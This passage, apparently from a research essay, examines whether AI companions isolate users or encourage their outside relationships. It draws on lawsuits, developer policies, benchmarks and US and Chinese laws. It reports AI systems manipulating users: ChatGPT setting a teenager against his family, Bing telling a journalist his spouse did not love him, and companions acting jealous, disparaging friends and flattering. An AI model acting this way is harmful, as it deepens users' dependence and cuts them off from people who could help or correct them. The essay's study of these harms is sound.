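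The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint comes closest to alleging that a chatbot set a user against his family. It quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had seen only what Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both the quotation and the count could be accurate, since each side selected from months of conversation. We can't tell from these selections which kind of reply influenced him more.

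According to Moore and colleagues, two legal organisations filed seven further suits against OpenAI in November 2025. The allegations included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Brooks is also suing OpenAI and claims that ChatGPT caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation. Milton described his case as under way in March 2026.

### The comparison with coercive relationships

Chen and Hiniker liken the worst of the behaviour they recorded to an abusive relationship. The sociologist Evan Stark, whose 2007 book *Coercive Control* changed how many researchers and lawmakers understand domestic abuse, treats isolation as one of an abuser's main tactics, along with intimidation and the control of everyday life. An abusive man might read his partner's messages, criticise her friends and make a scene each time she sees them. She sees her friends less often to keep the peace, and tells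 them less when she does. Eventually nobody else sees or hears enough of the relationship to tell her that his behaviour is not normal.

Some companions follow part of this pattern by acting jealous, claiming to understand the user as nobody else does, and making leaving painful. The user in the chat logs whose chatbot dismissed accounts from people they knew was in much the same position as a woman whose partner says her sister has always been envious. Both hear objections, but these don't help because a chatbot or partner they trust has already explained them away.

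The comparison with an abusive partner fails because a companion lacks an abuser's power over the user. It can't lock a door, take the user's salary or follow them to a party. The woman with the jealous companion changed one word in her messages and went on seeing her boyfriend, and the companion could not find out. An abusive partner might well have found out and punished her. People do stay with companions that upset them, but out of attachment or guilt rather than fear of what the companion will do.

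The comparison with coercion also fails on motive. An abuser isolates his partner because he gains from it, and he usually continues when she resists. No one has shown that a model has such a settled plan, and the same companion may praise a user's friends one day and express resentment of them the next, depending partly on what the user writes. The company behind it may profit from long conversations, but it doesn't know or care who Tom is. Treating every case as coercion would also overlook the users in the Claude study who withdrew from other people against the chatbot's advice.

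The companion's influence is harder for outsiders to spot than an abusive partner's. Friends often meet an abusive man and may notice how he talks to his partner or how quiet she becomes around him. They don't meet Maya's companion, and her evenings with it look like evenings on her phone. A friend who suspects coercion can rarely find out what a man says to his partner in private, but Maya's whole relationship with the companion is in writing, and she could let Tom read eight months of it.

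## What companies and laws require, and what is known to work

Maya's companion could suggest that she show Tom her conversations this evening. A model can support a user's other relationships in at least six ways. The table lists them from least to most interference with what the user wants to do, with an invented reply to Maya for each.

| What the companion does | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Avoids disparaging the user's friends | "That sounds like a painful evening. You and Ines have been close for years." |
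| Says what it cannot know | "I've only heard your side, and I haven't seen what Ines wrote to you beforehand." |
| Asks what someone close thinks | "Tom was at the dinner. What does he make of it?" |
| Helps rehearse a conversation | "Pretend I'm Ines. How would you tell me you were hurt, and what might I say back?" |
| Suggests a particular person or service | "Before you write to Ines, ask Tom whether she told him why she couldn't come." |
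| Limits sessions | "We've spent an hour on this, so I'm stopping for tonight. See what Tom says tomorrow." |

Larger interventions by the companion don't always do more good. If it only avoids disparaging Ines, Maya will think about the dinner as she did before. Asking about Tom is a small intervention, but it could lead her to someone who knows about the two requests. Ending the session is a large one, but she might spend the rest of the evening watching television.

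The companion can tell Maya in one sentence what it cannot know, so that she knows how far to trust its answer. In the earlier calculation, even if the companion had judged her account perfectly, its agreement should have raised her confidence only from 50% to 59%.

Rehearsal can reveal a gap in the user's account. Maya has to work out what Ines would say in her own defence to practise with a companion that plays her, and she may reread the messages to check. Owen might realise, while rehearsing a talk with his manager, that he doesn't know whether his colleagues lost shifts too. But a long rehearsal could leave him feeling that he has already dealt with the problem, as he felt on the Thursday when he didn't mention it to Rob.

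Whether a suggestion to ask somebody helps depends on who that person is. Rob could correct Owen because Rob had worked for the same manager. Allan Brooks's friends could not check his mathematics, so advice to talk to someone he trusted might have sent him back to people who were already excited about his formula. For someone in danger, it is often right to suggest a service such as a crisis line, and companies and lawmakers have written rules for that case.

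### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". The section requires the assistant to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion, and forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful contact with other people. These rules have the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override them.

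In one of the section's examples, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand them. In the acceptable reply, the assistant suggests telling the friends how the user feels or talking to someone else the user trusts. In the unacceptable reply, the assistant agrees that people let you down and invites the user to focus on what the two of them already have. In another example, a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, and the assistant should help the user think about what has changed without answering for them.

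The section is about connection and independence more than accuracy. None of its examples shows the assistant sending the user to someone who knows something the assistant doesn't. An August 2026 update may help with that. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Maya's belief that Ines didn't bother to come is an unsupported premise, and not knowing about the messages is one of the companion's limits.

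OpenAI's additional principles for users under 18 include encouraging offline relationships. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, says the company trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. If a teenager seems to need more support, the model should encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people. For users of any age, it should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency.

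Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This leaves Claude to judge when to mention those other sources. Anthropic also runs a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm so that the company can direct users to professional help. The classifier would not flag Owen's plan to resign, because the plan is not a sign of either.

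In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by late November. Until then, it would limit their daily chat time, starting at two hours. Replika's terms of service restrict the app to adults. Both rules limit who may talk to a companion, but neither covers how the companion should treat an adult user's friends.

### How well models follow the rules

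OpenAI checks compliance mainly by grading replies. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations as concerning emotional reliance. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

OpenAI reported three measures of how much an update to GPT-5 had improved its replies to such users:

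- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader judged 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by 94%.
- In real use, the company estimated that unacceptable replies fell by about 80%.
- Mental health clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired replies.

The clinicians used a different baseline, so their figure is not directly comparable with the others. The automated result looks the most impressive, but it also depends most on OpenAI's own definitions. Across the sensitive topics OpenAI tested, clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% cannot mean that nearly every expert would approve.

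Neither Maya nor Owen would necessarily count as emotionally reliant. Both still see their friends, and neither has told a companion that it matters more than people do. A model could get full marks on this test without suggesting that Owen ask Rob. OpenAI comes closer to the idea of correction in its sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI, which says that real people "can surprise you, challenge you" and asks what makes conversations with the model feel easier.

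OpenAI also said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. It introduced dedicated tests for users under 18 with an August update to GPT-5.6, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects tested, including emotional reliance. The company chose hard cases for these tests, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

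#### An independent benchmark

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested models on a wider range of companionship behaviour. The researchers drew recurring themes, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. Three language models then wrote test messages on these themes, and the researchers kept 368. They sent each message to four models and had another model, Qwen-3, rate the replies.

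Qwen-3 checked for four traits that encourage companionship and four that set boundaries. The first group includes isolation, which means presenting the AI as better than human company, and the second includes redirecting the user to other people.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. The gap was largest for Google's Gemma-3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4. Isolating users from other people was the rarest of the traits that encourage companionship, and Qwen-3 usually rated it low or medium when it appeared. This fits the severe cases, in which hostility to other people was less well documented than pressure to keep talking.

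In one test message, the user told the AI that it was the only one who truly understood them. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it was glad to help and gently encouraged the user to nurture human relationships too. Gemma-3 replied that the message brightened its day and that it was there for the user, then asked what else was on their mind.

The models also differed in when they set boundaries. Claude was more likely than the others to point users towards people when messages were about love, friendship and similar subjects. When users described loneliness, grief or a difficult time, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues' conclusion that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable therefore fits Claude better than o3-mini.

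The results are a baseline from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced these models. Each test was a single message, so the results can't show what a model does after eight months of conversation. The benchmark also counts follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a way of retaining the user. A companion that tried to correct Maya by asking "What does Tom make of it?" might therefore score worse than one that just sympathised.

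*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses the benchmark's ratings, including the one for isolation, on replies to simulated users who disclose things about themselves. It uses three judges instead of one, and all three chose different ratings in about 1.57% of cases. Judges who picked at random from low, medium and high would all differ 22% of the time (6 of 27 combinations), so the ratings are far from random, although judges with the same bias would also agree.

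These benchmarks all grade what the model writes. None of them measures whether a user then rings a friend.

### What the law requires

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York also requires a notice that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. California requires such a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If an operator in California knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break.

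These laws cover disclosure, breaks and crises, but do not require companies to protect the user's other relationships. The three-hour reminders also miss much heavy use. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never get one. That person would see only the opening notice in New York, and an adult in California might see nothing if they could not reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person.

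#### China's measures

In the last days of 2025, China proposed draft rules for AI that resembles humans in how it communicates and thinks, and engages people emotionally (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* reports that the draft would have banned designs intended to replace real-world social interaction. Providers would also have had to guide users on emotional boundaries, warn them about dependence and step in when they showed signs of distress or addiction.

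China's government adopted final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and they took effect on 15 July. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the Cyberspace Administration of China among the five agencies that issued them. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the measures include specific requirements on emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors.

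Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* places the final design requirement in Article 10. The draft banned designs meant to replace social interaction, but the final version may not, so it would be a mistake to cite the ban as current law without checking that article. Because the draft ban covered only designs with that purpose, a company could build a companion to entertain people, find that some users stopped seeing their friends, and deny that it had intended this.

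#### New laws for minors

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a second law, which prohibits a dozen kinds of companion feature for users under 18. These include building emotional dependency (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*) and pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The law takes effect on 1 January, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 (Xinhua, 2026).

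The law therefore goes well beyond disclosure by barring a companion from competing with a child's friends. But none of these reported prohibitions requires a companion to direct a child to anyone else.

Some of the restrictions may affect correction as well as attachment. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, writes that they cover flattery, simulated emotions, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before. Less flattery should make a companion's agreement more informative. But limits on opinions and memory could weaken correction if they make a companion less likely to tell a teenager that she seems unfair to a friend, or to remind her that she called the same friend thoughtful last week.

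California also added protections for minors in September 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Levy reports that legislation signed that month requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit. An audit could examine whether a companion draws children away from their families, but only if the assessors treat that as a risk.

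These laws may also change what adults see. In California, an operator that doesn't determine users' ages has to treat adults as minors. Brinsa says that New York's law similarly gives each user the child's version until the company establishes that the user is an adult, and that the law's definition can cover general-purpose assistants.

### What is known about effects

The best evidence that changing an AI's design affects whom people want to consult comes from a three-week trial on flattery, a topic missing from the table of interventions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a neutral AI kept a slightly stronger preference for asking friends and family than people who used a sycophantic one, without the neutral AI having to tell them to call a friend. The trial did not record whom they actually asked.

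#### Reminders that the companion is not human

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticise mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people who deliberately seek out a chatbot already know this, so a reminder is unlikely to reduce their risk much. It could also make distress worse for someone who is already isolated.

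This might happen to the housebound man, for example. He already knows he is talking to a machine. A notice saying so on Wednesday night may remind him that no person is there, and his friend doesn't come until Sunday. A message suggesting that he ring her would at least give him something to do about being alone.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo present an argument, not trial results, and they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. They want researchers to study how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). New York and California are among the states that ask for reminders, according to WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station. Both the lawmakers' assumption that reminders help and the claim that they harm isolated users are plausible but unproven.

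Research on related questions mostly supports the sceptics, who doubt that it helps to remind users that a companion is an AI. Some of the teenagers on Reddit felt guilty about neglecting a chatbot they knew was not real. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not make its flattery less effective. Tomaino's participants argued back less when they believed they were debating an AI, so a reminder might make some users more willing to accept what their companion says.

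Reminders could do more for a user who has begun to think the companion is conscious. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warmer AI shifted people's beliefs slightly in that direction. Regular reminders might slow that shift, but in a delusional spiral the chatbot could explain them away, much as ChatGPT explained away the silence of the agencies Brooks emailed.

#### Breaks and session limits

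OpenAI says it has added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Its announcement gives compliance rates for the model's replies, but no figures on whether users took breaks or what they did next.

Zhao and colleagues paid people to accept a two-week block on AI services, which slightly increased their contact with others. This is the closest experimental evidence, but a paid block is a much stronger measure than a reminder, which a user can dismiss in a second.

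That trial also gives a reason to doubt that shorter sessions alone would do much, since its benefits seemed to come more from people having to ask others for help than from the time they gained. If Owen gets his answer in the first ten minutes, a one-hour limit comes too late to make him ask someone else. He would be more likely to ask Rob if the companion withheld its view until he had done so.

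Limits can also fail or do harm. Nearly half of the companion users in the Elon survey regularly used two or more chatbots, so many could switch to another when they reach a limit. The grief of Replika users after the 2023 update suggests that a sudden restriction can hurt people who are strongly attached, though losing a companion's familiar personality is much worse than having to wait until the next day.

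#### Referrals and rehearsal

Referrals don't work for everyone. Some of the most reliant users in the study by Sharma and colleagues avoided other people even though Claude had recommended seeking support elsewhere. In the Raine case, OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals by ChatGPT, but that count doesn't show how Adam responded to them. These are hard cases, however, and someone like Owen, who has nothing against his friends, may be much easier to persuade.

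A companion's suggestion to talk to a friend could be worthwhile even if Owen usually ignored it. In the earlier example, he took only two of his ten problems to friends, who corrected 0.4 of his misjudgments on average. Suppose the companion suggests a suitable friend for each of the other eight, and he follows a quarter of the suggestions. He then takes four problems to friends, who correct 0.8 misjudgments on average. That is twice as many as before, but still fewer than the 1.2 they corrected when he brought them six problems.

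The estimate of a quarter may be too low. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three quarters of the people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. But the trial did not test referrals separately, and asking a friend about one's own mistake is harder than following much of the advice people take.

Rehearsal has more direct support. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, preparing with AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation. The experiment measured actual conversations with another person rather than stated preferences. But a user who rehearses every quarrel for months might eventually rehearse instead of talking to the other person.

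#### Bringing the other person in

A companion can also take part in a conversation between two people. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides people who are close to each other through shared memories. In a study with 48 participants, it improved mood and sense of connection more than a simpler chatbot that only prompted participants to remember things, though the simpler one also helped.

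The study was small and concerned closeness, not false beliefs. Pleasant memories are also much easier to share than a grievance. But unlike all the other interventions, this arrangement gives the chatbot both people's accounts. If Maya and Ines discussed the dinner with a chatbot together, Ines could mention the two requests herself.

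## Whether models should encourage outside relationships

People who want companions to protect their users' friendships may have any of three rules in mind:

1. A companion should not discourage its user's relationships with other people.
2. It should encourage those relationships when the user shows signs of isolation.
3. It should encourage them by default, for every user.

The three positions are non-discouragement, encouragement for isolated users, and default encouragement. People sometimes defend one with evidence that supports only another. If a chatbot tells a boy that his family never loved him, that is a good reason for non-discouragement, but it doesn't show that Maya's companion should ask about Tom.

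The easiest position to defend is that models should not discourage outside relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) quotes a 2023 conversation in which the journalist Kevin Roose told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was happily married. The chatbot replied that he and his spouse did not love each other, and that he was unhappy because he was not with the chatbot. Hardly anyone would defend that reply. But some users do ask for jealousy, and Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". A jealous character in a story need not be a problem, as long as it doesn't press the user to cancel real plans with other people.

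The rule can't be absolute, because a companion should be free to tell someone that a partner who hits them is dangerous. A sensible version would let the companion criticise how a particular person treats the user, but not disparage people in general or offer itself as the alternative.

Whether a companion should do more than avoid discouraging outside relationships depends partly on what counts as harm. Knox and colleagues say that a companion harms its user if the user ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a man would have discussed his divorce with nobody, and his companion listens but never suggests he talk to anyone else. He is no worse off than he would have been without it, but he may be worse off than with a companion that had asked about his brother. Knox and colleagues add that failing to benefit someone is not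 in itself a harm, which makes his case hard to classify. Anyone who compares having a companion only with not having one will probably conclude that it is enough for the companion not to discourage outside relationships.

### The user's longer-term interest

The usual argument for going further is that other people's company is good for users in the long run, even on evenings when they would rather talk to an AI companion. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what a person wants now and what that person wants for themselves, as with a smoker who would like a cigarette but also wants to quit. Similarly, if Maya wants to have friends in five years' time, a companion that talks to her until midnight whenever she likes could be serving what she wants now at the expense of what she wants for herself.

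The evidence that human company is better for people is decent but not overwhelming. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, and in the texting trial a fellow student relieved loneliness better than a chatbot did. A loneliness researcher writing in Fortune (2026) suggests this is because people need to matter to others, not just have support on demand. An old man who phones his neighbour every morning matters to her, since she would come round if he didn't ring. An AI companion may write that it missed him, but his absence wouldn't have disrupted any plans.

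This argument depends on facts that could change. Knox and colleagues think companions might one day offer healthier relationships than people can. They list this as a harmful trait, because users might come to see other people as inferior or a burden, but they concede that it could improve some measures of well-being. If companions did come to offer healthier relationships, concern for users' welfare alone would no longer be a reason to encourage them to spend time with friends.

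#### Paternalism

Adults may also object that their friendships are none of a companion's business. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them to do anything. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people can reasonably regard a robot as a friend, even by Aristotle's demanding standard of friendship. If he is right, a companion that urges its user to find real friends belittles a friendship the user already has.

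Both positions allow encouragement. Mill objected to compulsion, but he thought it proper to reason or even plead with someone for their own good. Danaher thinks robots can complement and enhance friendships between people, so he has no reason to object if a companion mentions Tom.

But Mill had human advisers in mind. A companion may have months of Maya's confidences to draw on, and it can raise the subject every evening without tiring. If she has to sit through the advice each time to have the conversation she wants, it is no longer quite like a friend's pleading. The charge of paternalism, which is weak against a single suggestion, is much stronger when she can't switch the advice off.

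The comparison with the smoker also needs care, because a designer can attribute almost any deeper wish to a user. The smoker knows that they want to quit, but the company is guessing about Maya unless she has expressed a similar wish. Her companion could ask during the first week whether she would like it to bring up the people in her life, and ask again a few months later. Her answers would be better evidence of what she wants than any inference from her hours of use.

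#### Rejection

A suggestion to talk to someone else can feel like a brush-off, particularly to a person who has just admitted something for the first time. Data & Society's *Social Snacks* quotes Trevor, who thinks people have become isolated because they are afraid of being judged. If someone with that fear tells a companion about his depression and it immediately asks whether he has spoken to his friends, he may feel rejected even by the companion.

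Knox and colleagues propose gentler replies, such as "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." This reply should not hurt anyone, but it suits a user who is already leaving, so it won't persuade anybody to go. Like the "you always have me" that Chen and Hiniker recorded, it also makes the companion what the user comes back to. A companion would probably do better to first respond properly to what the user has told it, and then ask who else knows.

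### Users who have nobody to ask

A model may encourage outside relationships when the user has nobody to go to. Fair Observer's *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real* (2026) points out that for some people the alternative to an AI companion may be no connection at all. Data & Society lists cost, distance, exhaustion, stigma, disability, trauma and relationships that don't feel safe among the causes of isolation. Someone affected by any of the last four might live in a crowded house and still have nobody to turn to.

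SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Of these, 90% reported loneliness, and 30 volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are the students' own accounts, and nobody knows what they would have done without the app. Even so, the accounts make it risky to design a companion that constantly sends such people elsewhere.

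SmarterArticles also reports on a paper that focuses on this unevenness. In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that people with strong families and networks tend to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, while isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute. Isolated people then get less practice with others and may lose social skills, which the researchers call social deskilling. As a result, companions benefit people who are already well connected and leave isolated people further behind.

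The paper builds a framework from existing studies and includes no new trial, so it leaves open, as they do, whether isolation comes before or after heavy use. Kraut's team found a precedent in their second study, a "rich get richer" pattern among new internet users. SmarterArticles notes that a lonely person in a 1990s chat room, unlike someone using an AI companion, was at least talking to people.

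Isolated users deserve the most attention if the three researchers are right, but encouraging outside relationships by default would probably help them less than users who already have friends. If every companion suggested once a week that its user take a problem to somebody else, and users with friends followed a quarter of these suggestions, Maya would consult someone 13 times a year and a man who knows nobody would consult no one. The researchers' recommendations include both regulation and support for real-world connection, and much of that support would have to come from people and institutions outside the app.

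### The developer's interest in continued use

Some critics argue that a companion that says nothing about the user's other relationships is not neutral, because its maker profits when the user comes back. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that companions may turn emotional vulnerability into a source of profit, since children, grieving people and isolated people are among the most likely to form intense attachments. Muldoon and Parke (2025) similarly argue in *Cruel companionship* that companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, which its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. If encouraging outside relationships reduces engagement, a company has a reason not to build that encouragement into its companion.

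Profiting from returning customers doesn't prove that a company harms them. A therapist who charges by the session gains from a patient who never recovers, yet few people conclude that therapy is bad. The difference is that therapists have professional duties. Knox and colleagues suggest that, by the standards of therapy, an AI companion's tendency to foster dependence or discourage outside connections would be malpractice, at least ethically.

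The incentive also depends on how a company charges. A company that charges per message earns more from a long quarrel, while one that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same from ten minutes as from three hours, and spends more on computing for the three hours. The flat-fee company wants Maya to renew her subscription, but as long as she does, it could send her to Tom every week without losing anything.

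Companies can also have poor motives for encouraging outside relationships. OpenAI cited ChatGPT's referrals to outside help in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit. A company worried about lawsuits might add referrals to every difficult conversation, and users would soon learn to skip them.

The commercial argument is therefore a strong reason for companions not to discourage outside relationships, and for outsiders to check how companions talk about users' friends. It explains why a company might neglect to encourage these relationships, but it is not a separate reason to think that encouragement helps users.

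### Friction and the candid companion

Encouraging outside relationships could also make users' beliefs more accurate, whether or not it makes them happier. In *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the social psychologist Anat Perry defends the value of company that disagrees with us and argues that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. Perry adds in *Scientific American*'s *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that the flattery is subtle, and that people notice more of it the longer they work with a chatbot.

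Myra Cheng similarly worries, in a 2026 article from Stanford University, that AI makes it very easy to avoid the friction with other people that can be productive in a healthy relationship. One test question came from someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. The girlfriend especially, but also most friends, would have responded more bluntly.

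Perry's argument is best taken as a defence of people who object when they have grounds to, because friction does not always correct mistakes. A brother who sneers at every plan, for example, causes plenty of friction without making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

A companion could conceivably correct a user as well as a friend could. Knox and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from what they call unconditional amiability, in which a companion always likes the user. An amiable companion can still correct a mistake, although Knox and colleagues suspect that constant warmth makes people less tolerant of friction elsewhere. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) quotes a woman called Kay, who says her AI husband, Jack, is generally agreeable but "isn't afraid to tell me no". In the same article, Alex Cardinell, chief executive of the companion company Nomi.AI, calls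 sycophancy the hardest problem in the field and says models have no internal concept of truth, so they affirm whatever a user tells them. That is too pessimistic, given how well chatbots have argued against conspiracy theories. Developers can make candid companions, and a user who distrusts one can ask several.

This is a good reply for public questions, such as whether two drugs interact, but not for questions about Ines's dinner, because several candid models would know no more about it than one would.

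Another problem appears only when many people have companions. Knox and colleagues point out that users are influenced by other people's companions as well as their own. Suppose Maya asks a model about a job offer and then asks Tom, who puts the question to the same model and passes on its answer. She thinks Tom has given her a second opinion when he has only repeated the first. Knox and colleagues fear two opposite effects, which they offer as hypotheses to test. Companions that all give average advice could make people more alike, while agreeable ones could let each user drift into eccentric beliefs. The researchers doubt that these effects would cancel out. In either case, friends are a better check when they answer from their own knowledge.

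### Encouraging a second opinion instead

Maya needed one fact about a dinner, and she could have got it from Tom, the message thread, or another guest whom she doesn't like. None of these requires a close relationship, so a companion can encourage a second opinion without encouraging a relationship. It only has to tell the user that a question needs outside information and where they might find it.

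The gain can be large because a friend's answer can raise or lower a person's confidence. In the earlier example, Maya should have been 59% confident after a companion that judged her account perfectly agreed with her. Suppose she then asks the friend who agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, and that his errors don't depend on what she left out of her account. If he agrees, her confidence should rise to 74%. If he disagrees, it should fall to 32%.

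Several objections to encouragement are weaker here. A companion that says it has seen only half of the evidence is describing its own limits, which is less paternalistic than advising Maya on how to live and less likely to feel like rejection. Some people with no friends can still ring a pharmacist, write to a union or reread a letter.

A second opinion doesn't cure loneliness, and a user has to know there is something to ask. Owen didn't suspect he had a question about January. If he had complained to Rob in the car about his shifts, Rob would have told him anyway, because friends correct mistakes without being asked. A companion can make up for some of this by suggesting a second opinion before a major step, such as resigning.

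A companion that encouraged only isolated users to consult other people would not have prompted Owen, who plays football with four friends every week, or Maya, who goes out to dinner. To catch their mistakes, it would have to consider what they were asking. It should suggest checking with someone else when the user is about to do something hard to undo, and when the answer depends on private facts that it has only from the user.

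### Four users

#### A teenager with a hostile family

Jonah is sixteen and gay. His parents have often said that they would not have a gay child in the house, and he has told only his AI companion.

Under non-discouragement, the companion wouldn't tell him that his family will never love him or that nobody else will accept him. It could still agree that telling his parents now may be unsafe. That would leave him with an AI as his only confidant.

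Encouragement for isolated users would apply to Jonah, since he is hiding something important from everyone he knows, but it is hard to decide whom the companion should suggest. OpenAI wants its models to point teenagers in need of support towards parents, teachers or other trusted people. Telling his parents could mean losing his home, and even a kind teacher might ring his mother. A crude version of default encouragement, such as routinely telling teenagers to talk to their families, would be worse than saying nothing.

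A good reply would ask whether there is anyone he already trusts not to tell his parents, and mention a confidential helpline for gay and transgender teenagers, which would give him a second opinion without exposing him. His aunt may know much better how his parents would react, but asking her might reveal his secret.

Jonah's age is a further reason not to leave him with only the companion. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) summarises a commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by Arizona State University researchers, who took advice from a board of high school students. They examine how taking friendships, family conflict and romance to chatbots could change how young people learn to handle relationships. Jonah will have to learn about romance with other people at some point, and he has had less chance to practise than most of his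 classmates. Mill's objection to paternalism also doesn't apply to him in the same way, because Mill exempted children from it.

#### A person with a controlling partner

Dana's partner, Mark, reads her messages and sulks when she sees her sister. Dana tells her AI companion that she and Mark argue a lot and that it is mostly her fault.

A rule against discouraging relationships would do damage here if developers took it literally, because the companion could say nothing against Mark. The more sensible version would let it tell Dana that it is a warning sign when a partner reads her messages or cuts her off from her sister. Default encouragement carries a worse risk. A companion that supports all of Dana's relationships would also support the one with Mark, and might suggest a quiet evening together to talk things through, or help her rehearse a confrontation that puts her in danger.

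The companion has only Dana's account, so it can't tell how dangerous Mark is. If it judges him anyway, it might send her back to a violent man or talk her into leaving one who is merely grumpy. It can still usefully suggest that she talk to her sister, who could help if Mark is as bad as he sounds and might contradict Dana if he isn't. A domestic abuse service is valuable for a similar reason, since its staff have heard many such accounts and know what to ask. Suggesting the sister is good advice on almost any view of Mark, unless she takes his side or tells him what Dana said.

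Of the three rules, encouraging outside relationships for isolated users works best, provided that the companion treats the partner as a possible cause of the isolation rather than a cure for it. The companion should also ask whether the partner can read its conversation with the user before it writes down a helpline number.

#### A housebound widower

Arthur is 84. His wife and most of his friends have died, he can no longer manage the stairs, and he talks to his AI companion for much of the day. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), companions may particularly relieve loneliness in isolated and homebound people.

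A companion that merely avoids discouraging outside relationships does no harm to a user who has no friends. Encouraging every user and encouraging only those who seem isolated have the same effect on him, because he shows every sign of isolation. Either policy goes wrong if the companion keeps suggesting that he see friends, since each suggestion reminds him that he has none. A rule triggered by isolation will also keep triggering for the people who can't act on the advice, so it needs to specify when the companion should stop.

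Arthur's companion could help him in practical ways. Knox and colleagues mention ElliQ, a tabletop robot for people over 60 that helps them exchange messages and video calls with relatives. If Arthur's companion offers to ring his daughter in Canada while she is having breakfast, he can act on that encouragement. If she doesn't answer, having had the companion's company beforehand leaves him no worse off.

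He needs second opinions as well. Suppose he tells the companion that his daughter has stopped caring, because she hasn't rung for two weeks, and that he has halved his heart tablets because they make him dizzy. The nurse who calls on Tuesdays can deal with the tablets, but he shouldn't wait until then if he can phone a pharmacist today. Only his daughter can explain why she hasn't rung. The companion should suggest that he speak to both the pharmacist and his daughter, which he can do even if he has no social life.

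#### A contented user who has asked it to stop

Beth is 45, has a job she likes and describes her AI companion as the best part of her evening. It used to ask about her friends until she told it to stop.

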